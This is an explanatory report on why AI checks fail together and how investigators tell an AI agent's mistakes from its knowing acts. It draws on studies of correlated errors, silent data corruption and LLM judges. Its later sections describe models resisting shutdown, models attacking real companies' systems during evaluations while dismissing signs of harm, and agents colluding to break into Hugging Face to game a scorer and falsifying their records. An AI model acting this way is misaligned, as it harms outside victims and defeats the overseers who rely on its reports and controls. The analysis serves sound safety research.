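The main evidence about each company's failures is its own account, and each had reasons to present itself well. Anthropic, for instance, used its account to deny that it ever lowers quality to cope with high demand. But both companies admit to errors of judgement as well as technical faults, which makes their accounts more credible.

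### Processors that miscalculate

A fault can also lie in the hardware. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result without any error signal, and the program continues to use it. The cause is often a defect that appears only at certain temperatures, under heavy load or after long use. Error-correcting codes help protect stored or transmitted data, but they can miss a wrong calculation because its result looks like any other number.

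Such faults are rare in a single processor, but training a large model can take thousands of processors and several months. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it affected Gemini's training every week or two. Meta's figure includes only corruption that interrupted training and was then identified.

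To measure the effects, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for miscalculating. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both at once. They set up the calculations so that two healthy servers would give exactly the same results, which meant any difference was corruption.

In a test of separate parts of the model, 12 of the 15 servers produced wrong values. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on another the rate was below one in a trillion. Some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100. The errors often came in bursts with long periods of correct results between them, so a short test could miss a defective server. Some of the 15 had passed their tests at first and failed only after being used for training.

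The effect on each training step was small. On 12 of the servers, the error in the gradient, the set of numbers that determines how training adjusts the model, was never more than 2% of the gradient's size, and the largest error on any server was about 5%. Over a longer run, the loss, the measure of prediction error that developers watch most closely, stayed close to that on the healthy server. The models' parameters drifted apart, but that isn't necessarily harmful, because two sound training runs can also end with different parameters and perform equally well. The damage was clearer in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Most of the defective servers gave results similar to the healthy one, but on some the loss suddenly jumped, and in some cases this ruined the model.

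*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) also reports both brief jumps in the loss and lasting changes to the parameters. In its experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating the latest training step whenever a detector flagged it did much to limit the damage. This method depends on the detector catching the harmful faults.

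An alarm based on the loss may go off for the wrong errors. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately corrupted the training of two models with about 130 million parameters each. In 1% of the training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers in one part of the model and flipped four random bits in each. They then compared the peak and final loss with those of clean runs.

Corruption in most parts of the model's forward calculation, which produces its predictions, caused a large jump in the loss that later training mostly repaired. Corrupting the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The model converts queries and keys into attention weights between 0 and 1, so even a wildly wrong number produces an output of normal size, with the attention in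 the wrong place. An alarm triggered by sudden jumps in the loss would therefore tend to catch the faults that training repairs and miss the ones that last.

In the backward calculation, which produces the gradients, the location of the fault mattered less than the size of the numbers. Computers store part of each number as an exponent. Flipping exponent bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power of 2ʲ, so flipping bit 3 makes it 256 times as large. The reverse flip divides it by 256, which does little harm. Gradients are usually small and have many zeros in their exponents, so a random flip is more likely to enlarge them than shrink them.

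These were small models with artificial faults, and the corrupted runs lasted fewer than 1,000 steps, so the size of the effect in a large training run is unknown. Xia and colleagues propose calculating the queries and keys twice and comparing the results, monitoring the rest of the forward calculation for abnormal jumps in size, and scaling up the gradients so that flips tend to shrink them. Together, these measures made training 1.65% to 6.76% slower. The comparison assumes that the fault is temporary and won't affect both calculations in the same way, so it would miss a permanent processor defect that gave the same wrong answer twice.

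## Why do several checks miss the same mistake?

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if they are independent, meaning that the second is as likely to catch an error that the first missed as it is to catch any other. But the first check probably missed those errors for a reason, and the second may miss them for the same reason. In the worst case, both checks miss exactly the same errors, and 10% still get through. A developer who knows only the two miss rates can't tell where between 0% and 10% the share of errors that both miss lies.

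### Why separately built checks still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the effect for N-version programming. In this method, several teams each write the same program from one specification, and a majority vote decides each output. Their argument applies equally to checks.

Of all the checks that developers might have built for a certain job, a share θ(*x*) would miss error *x*. This share is near 0 for an obvious error and near 1 for a subtle one. A randomly chosen check misses a randomly chosen error with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all errors.

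Now pick two checks separately. For one particular error, the two picks have nothing to do with each other, so both checks miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging this over all errors gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so the same result can be written as

P(both miss) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which both checks would miss an error if their misses were independent. The second is zero only if every error is equally hard to catch, and otherwise it is positive. Two checks therefore miss the same error more often than independence predicts whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, even if their developers never communicated.

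In an invented example, 90% of errors are easy and 10% are hard. The probability that a check misses an error, θ, is 0.02 for easy errors and 0.5 for hard ones. One check misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.8% of all errors. Two checks both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%.

| Checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.46% | 2.5% |
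| 3 | 0.03% | 1.25% |

The first check catches nearly all the easy errors. Hard errors are only 10% of the total, but they make up 74% of the errors that get past one check and 99% of those that get past two. From the third check on, each added check only halves the number of errors that get through.

Even checks that rarely miss mistakes can miss the same ones more often than independent checks would, because the excess depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on the average miss rate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than 10% of the possible programs fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among 5 programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation in difficulty, the vote needs 17 programs to fail that rarely.

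Majority voting can make errors more likely. On an input where 60% of programs fail, a single program is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time. If each check can stop an action on its own, adding another never lets more errors through, but it does add its own false alarms.

### How different methods can beat independence

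In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both checks come from the same pool, so the errors that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs developed by different methods. According to Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they argued that this kind of diversity may make the combined system more reliable. For a check A and a check B built by different methods, the formula becomes

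P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If errors that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than it would if A and B missed errors independently.

In a variant of the invented example, check B also has a θ of 0.5 on 10% of the errors, but a different 10% from check A's. Each check still misses 6.8%. The share of errors that both miss is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.23%, half the rate for independent checks and about a tenth of the rate for two checks with the same weakness. A developer who can choose the second check would therefore gain more from one with different weaknesses than from one with a slightly lower miss rate.

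### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

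Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent (a figure implied by the study's test statistic). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university, 3,000 miles away, failed on all of them. The expected number of shared failures between those two by chance was less than one.

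Some students made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Several forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the second point between the others or at one end. These were errors in geometry and numerical analysis that a programmer with a similar education could easily repeat. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others.

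Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles criticized the experiment. They said the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem small. In their own experiment with six programs, they found 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults doesn't measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had seen this in their own data, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the programs. They could find no statistical test of independence in the UCLA publications. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test for independence and also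 found that the failures weren't independent.

The critics' case may have been stronger than it looks in Knight and Leveson's reply, since Knight and Leveson chose the quotations. But Knight and Leveson had data on independence, and the critics did not. The critics also claimed that stricter development methods would remove the shared faults, but this remained untested. Some readers thought Knight and Leveson had concluded more than they did. They said that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it fails. Majority voting was a large improvement in their experiment, where the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average majority of three failed on 0.004%.

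In 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents shared failures. Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three. This threefold gain was much smaller than the roughly seventeenfold gain from the students' programs, but the two groups differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the agents' similarity alone.

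The two teams disagree about the cause of the shared failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which they had taken word for word from the 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity had played no part in the shared faults they found. If Ron and colleagues are right about the agents, switching to another model would not remove those failures, because every model would be given the same unclear text. A check that works from the user's original request, such as "clean up old branches", would have the same problem.

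### Different language models, same wrong answer

Language models from different companies learn from much the same text, and they often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models were somewhat more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies.

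Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree just by both being right. If they are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82%. A measure that Goel and colleagues built on counts only the agreement beyond that:

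similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probabilities each model gives to the options.

Shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. A grader that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice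 versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that, across nine graders, models more similar to the grader tended to get higher grades, even after adjusting for accuracy. They don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher grades, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

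Later work in other fields gives much the same picture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites as typical among people. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between the errors, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.)

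*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Switching to a different model therefore reduces the overlap but leaves much of it. The paper gives similar training text, features of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key as possible reasons for the overlap. Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate the overlap among the best models, because every model that gives the correct answer is then marked wrong, and they all appear to make the same mistake.

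### What a panel of models is worth

Developers often have several models vote on whether an answer is good. A standard formula converts such a panel into an equivalent number of independent voters:

effective votes = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

where *N* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models are worth fewer than two independent votes.

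Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven companies that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they made mistakes independently. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%.

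Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent voters would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two replies. GPT‑5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Each made only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs, so the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.42 to 0.68. Using different companies' models didn't seem to help, since the average correlation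 between leading models' errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

The correlation can be put back into the opening sum. If two checks each miss a share *p* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two checks each missed 10% of errors and had the same 0.56 correlation as those three judges, 6.0% of errors would get past both, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. Judging replies is a different task from stopping an agent's harmful actions, so the correlation between checks on an agent could well be higher or lower.

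Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models' errors overlapped much less with those of five small open models, with an average correlation of 0.07. At that level, two checks that each miss 10% of mistakes would both miss 1.6% of them. But the small models were much less accurate. The three leading models voting alone reached 93.3% accuracy, while a panel of 11 that included small models reached 91.5%.

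Prompting one model in different ways is an easier way to try to make checks diverse, but it seems to achieve little. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that using a different reasoning strategy for each attempt at competition mathematics did not help. Hossain and colleagues found that, on their main dataset, two judges using the same style of prompt shared no more errors than two using different styles.

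How the developer combines the answers also matters. In the test on Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the vote got wrong. A system that sent every disagreement to a person would therefore flag most of the vote's errors, but it would also flag many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

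### A person and a classifier on the same commands

A human reviewer might catch mistakes that an AI check misses, because people learn differently from models. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command in a permission prompt. The table and sums below use Anthropic's published counts to calculate how often the human and the AI check both failed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
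|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers missed 910 and the classifier missed 116. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053), but they both missed 110. Adding a tester to the classifier would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, reducing the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

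Some commands were probably harder for both the testers and the classifier to recognise, which partly explains why both missed them. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the testers' inattention mattered more than this overlap. They missed 86% of all the commands, so even if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped only about 16 of its 116 misses.

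The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's version of the formula could be negative for vague requests, where the classifier has to guess what an attentive user already knows. Anthropic's study couldn't measure this because it used only clearly dangerous commands.

### What the Swiss cheese picture leaves out

Several checks often miss the same mistake because a single cause weakens them all. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate for safety. The unit tests in Wu's personal assistant likewise missed faults because they shared the code's wrong assumptions. James Reason, the psychologist who also separated slips from violations, compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through when the holes line up. His model is useful because it directs attention to all the defences that failed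 and not just to the last person who made an error, but its moving holes suggest that they line up by bad luck rather than through a common cause.

The picture also leaves out the size of the holes, which differed greatly between Anthropic's testers and its classifier. It doesn't show false alarms either, so every extra slice looks like an improvement.

Checks can also affect each other. Experts partly noticed the problem with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, but the company gave their views less weight because the checks that missed it had shown good results.

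## How can investigators tell a mistake from an intended act?

When a harmful action has passed every check, investigators often cannot tell from the log alone whether it was a mistake or intended. The log of the PocketOS deletion, for example, would look the same whether the agent thought the volume was a test copy, knew it had no permission to use the token but wanted to finish its task, or knew it was destroying live data.

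These explanations differ in what the agent believed and what it was trying to achieve. Investigators can't observe either directly, so they have to ask which explanation makes the evidence more likely:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the act was knowing ÷ chance of the evidence if it was a mistake)

In a hypothetical case, investigators at first consider a knowing act and a mistake equally likely. They then discover that the agent erased the record of its command, which they would expect after 20% of knowing acts but only 1% of mistakes, so the odds of a knowing act rise to 20 to 1. If they had instead discovered that the agent apologised, which they would expect after 95% of knowing acts and 90% of mistakes, the odds would have risen only to 1.06 to 1.

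### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What people had told the system | Whether a false belief had an innocent source | The system may have had good reason to doubt what it was told |
| Reasoning it wrote before acting | Whether it noticed a risk or a limit without prompting | Models don't write down everything that affects their actions |
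| Its answers to later questions | Whether it can recognise the problem | The answers change with the wording of the question |
| Reruns with different facts | Whether a false belief caused the act | The edited situation may be unrealistic |
| Reruns with clearer instructions | Whether unclear instructions caused the act | A clearer order may also be a stronger one |
| Reruns with nothing changed | Whether the act was a fluke or a tendency | A consistent misunderstanding also recurs |
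| Attempts to hide something | Whether it expected an objection | Openness doesn't rule out a knowing act |
| Internal activity | Whether it represented something that it did not write | The tools that read this activity can give false readings |

Reruns are probably the most useful way to tell a mistake from an intended act. Investigators can return an AI model to a point just before the harmful act, change one fact and see how often the model still does it. Investigators of human accidents have no equivalent, because they can't put a pilot back in the cockpit a hundred times with one instrument changed.

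### The shutdown study

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models had sabotaged a shutdown. While solving a series of maths problems, the models received a warning that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. One possible explanation was self-preservation.

In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether unclear instructions could be a simpler explanation for why models had not complied with a shutdown order. The models had been given a task and an order that would prevent them from finishing it, and it was unclear which took priority. The researchers built a similar environment and varied the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

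| Situation | Compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions say that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| The instructions add that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

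OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, in 500 runs each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The fourth situation is the most informative because a model that wanted to survive would have had the most reason to resist there.

Gemini's written reasoning is also consistent with confusion. In 89% of the runs where it had a plain warning and still didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it had to solve. Sometimes it did nothing because, according to its reasoning, that was how to accept a shutdown, and the strict count recorded this as a failure. The clearer instructions also corrected that misunderstanding.

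The researchers concluded that this environment was better evidence of the risk of accidents than of a model pursuing its own agenda. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and they thought the resistance might return if the environment changed.

Palisade's clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than theirs. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and confirms that the strength and clarity of the instruction matter. But models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Confusion about priorities doesn't easily explain this,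 since developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message.

Another objection was that the study had explained the behaviour without making it less worrying. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so safety researchers have long expected capable systems to avoid shutdown. On this view, the results with clearer instructions showed only that today's models prioritize instructions over finishing the task. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a prompt can limit a goal it supplies, but not one that a model carries from task to task. Palisade's side agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to finish the task rather than a general wish to survive.

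The test has a further weakness, because the new wording both clarified what the user wanted and made the order more forceful. A model that had been unsure would now comply, but so would one that had understood the first warning and put the maths first anyway. To tell these two cases apart, investigators have to change what the model knows without giving it a new order.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

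In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. The instructions also did not limit where the models could search.

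Anthropic first judged that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation.

In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. By then it had rerun the models from various points in the incidents, and the results differed between models.

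Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, but it assumed that the company, whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's, was taking part in the exercise. When Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the model still acted on the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. The rate dropped to 23% when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted, and nearly all of those actions only read information. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The attack seems to have depended on a false belief about permission. The model was also careless, because it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

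Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Early on, it had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described about 1% as real.

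If the false belief had caused the attack, evidence against it should have made the model less likely to go ahead. When the model saw stronger signs that the situation was real just before it committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

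These results fit recklessness best, which in many legal systems means knowingly taking an unjustified risk without wanting the harm. The model continued when it thought it might do real harm, which doesn't fit a simple misunderstanding, but it mostly stopped when it was certain, which doesn't fit a wish to do harm. Anthropic also calls this recklessness, along with "biased reasoning", by which it means reading the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. Under DeepMind's broad definition of "know", this would be misalignment, since the model was able to recognise the evidence.

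An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. After breaking into one outside system, it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic presented the stop as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions depended on earlier ones, it might have carried on indefinitely.

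Other reruns suggest that this model had no particular tendency to continue. When the instructions let it end an impossible task without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempts to hide evidence. But it was assessing its own products and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

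### The Hugging Face incident

In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The evidence of what these agents knew is much clearer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' written reasoning and messages. Two of these researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

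OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how it worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's attempts to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents.

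An admission like this is stronger evidence than Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 may have made those claims to give itself a reason to continue, while an agent has no obvious reason to write, unprompted and before acting, that what it is about to do is wrong. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, so the available information was enough for an agent to see the problem. But more than 90% of the agents active in the group during the attack joined it.

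Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. This is good evidence that the agents expected the scorer to reject what they had done, but weaker evidence that they meant to deceive OpenAI's staff.

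The agents mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. This error helps explain why they thought the attack was worthwhile, but they had no false belief about whether it was allowed.

OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models seem to have had much the same purpose, to complete a task that was often impossible. They differed mainly in what they knew. Opus 4.7 wrongly thought it had permission, Mythos 5 ignored signs that it might be doing real harm, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were out of bounds. None of them seems to have wanted to harm its victims as an end in itself.

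The Hugging Face findings also have limits. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any other important removals. The agents' reasoning may not fully explain why they acted. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to establish whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training reinforced its behaviour. Investigators could use reruns and training records to help answer those questions.

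### Why a confession is weak evidence

After deleting PocketOS's database, the agent wrote what its user called a confession. When someone asks a model why it did something, the model writes a new text based on the conversation so far, including the question. It can read the same log as the investigators, but it doesn't necessarily have access to whatever made it choose the action. Its training may also have taught it to apologize to angry users.

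The wording of a question can reverse a model's answer. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, it said every time that it did not have permission. The second question may have helped the model think more carefully, in which case the answer shows what it could work out afterwards, not what it had in mind during the attack.

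Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to between 1% and 2% when asked why it was going ahead. When it admitted possible harm and faced this kind of question, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

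Models will also admit to reasoning that they never did. Anthropic gave two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the older models' transcripts to continue. When asked whether the reasoning so far had been biased, both said yes almost every time. They were probably right, but they can't have been remembering the reasoning, because another model had written it.

An agent's later explanations are still useful as leads. If it says that it guessed what a storage volume was for, investigators can check the log for any attempt to look it up. Anthropic trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns or readings of internal activity, because researchers have more experience interpreting what models write. But it is most confident in results that compare different conditions, and a single confession doesn't provide such a comparison.

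### Telling a false statement from a lie

Investigators face a similar problem when an agent makes a false report, such as saying that all its tests passed. The agent may have misread the results, or it may have known that some tests failed. The MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues published in 2025, separates these cases by measuring what a model believes as well as what it says.

The benchmark first asks the model a neutral question to find out what it believes. It then puts the model under some pressure to say something else, for example by having it speak for a company with an embarrassing secret. Comparing the statement with the belief shows whether the model is honest, and comparing the belief with the facts shows whether it is accurate.

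| | The model's belief is true | The model's belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| **It says what it believes** | Correct statement | Honest mistake |
| **It says the opposite** | Lie | Lie that happens to be true |

An ordinary accuracy test checks only whether the final statement is true, so it can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so greater knowledge doesn't by itself make a model's reports reliable.

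Investigators could use the same method on an agent by restarting it from just before the false report, asking neutrally how many tests had failed, and comparing the answer with what it reported. This works only if the model has a stable belief to measure. Mythos 5's answers about whether its surroundings were real depended on when and how Anthropic asked, so a single neutral question would not have shown what it believed.

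### Two opposite errors

Investigators can mistake confusion for intent. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Some researchers credited apes with language based on striking anecdotes. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of Nim's signing copied or responded to the trainers' signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, and the use of words such as "pretends", which presuppose the intention the researchers are trying to prove. They don't claim that AI systems can't scheme. In the DeepMind shutdown study, researchers provided the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for by changing the instructions and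 measuring again.

Investigators can also excuse a repeated pattern as a series of errors. Anthropic came close to doing this in July, and others repeated its account. For example, a GeekWire opinion piece said that Claude had believed it had no internet access and that "belief is what failed".

Anthropic later ran Mythos 5 through 150 simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. It took a severely harmful action in 82% of them, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever Mythos 5 acted harmfully, it claimed the situation was fake in some way. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test tried to provoke such behaviour, and this time the model was right that the situation was fake.

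The direction of a model's errors is better evidence of intent than their repetition, since a model can make the same honest mistake every time. A model that was simply confused about whether its surroundings were real should sometimes mistake a simulation for reality and stop unnecessarily. If its errors nearly always give it a reason to continue, its drive to finish the task is probably influencing what it believes.

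That drive can come from training, so a developer can bear some responsibility even when nobody intended the harm. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed. It released the other version, which its employees found more usable. In September, it said that leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

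## How can undetected mistakes be found and counted?

Undetected mistakes raise no alarms, so a developer needs another source of evidence to find and count them, such as the contents of a database, a person's review of actions that looked fine, or a user's complaint. The main methods differ in cost and in which mistakes they tend to miss.

| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
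| Comparing an agent's report with what happened | Access to the system's records and a definition of the right result | Harm outside the records it compares |
| Rules that must always hold | Someone has to think of the rules | Errors that break no rule |
| Auditing a random sample of actions that raised no alarm | Reviewers' time | Rare errors |
| Reports from users | Users' time and trust | Errors that users can't see |
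| Reviewing near misses | Detailed records | Errors that left no trace |
| A second check with different information | Building and running another check | Errors that are hard for both checks |

### Comparing the report with what happened

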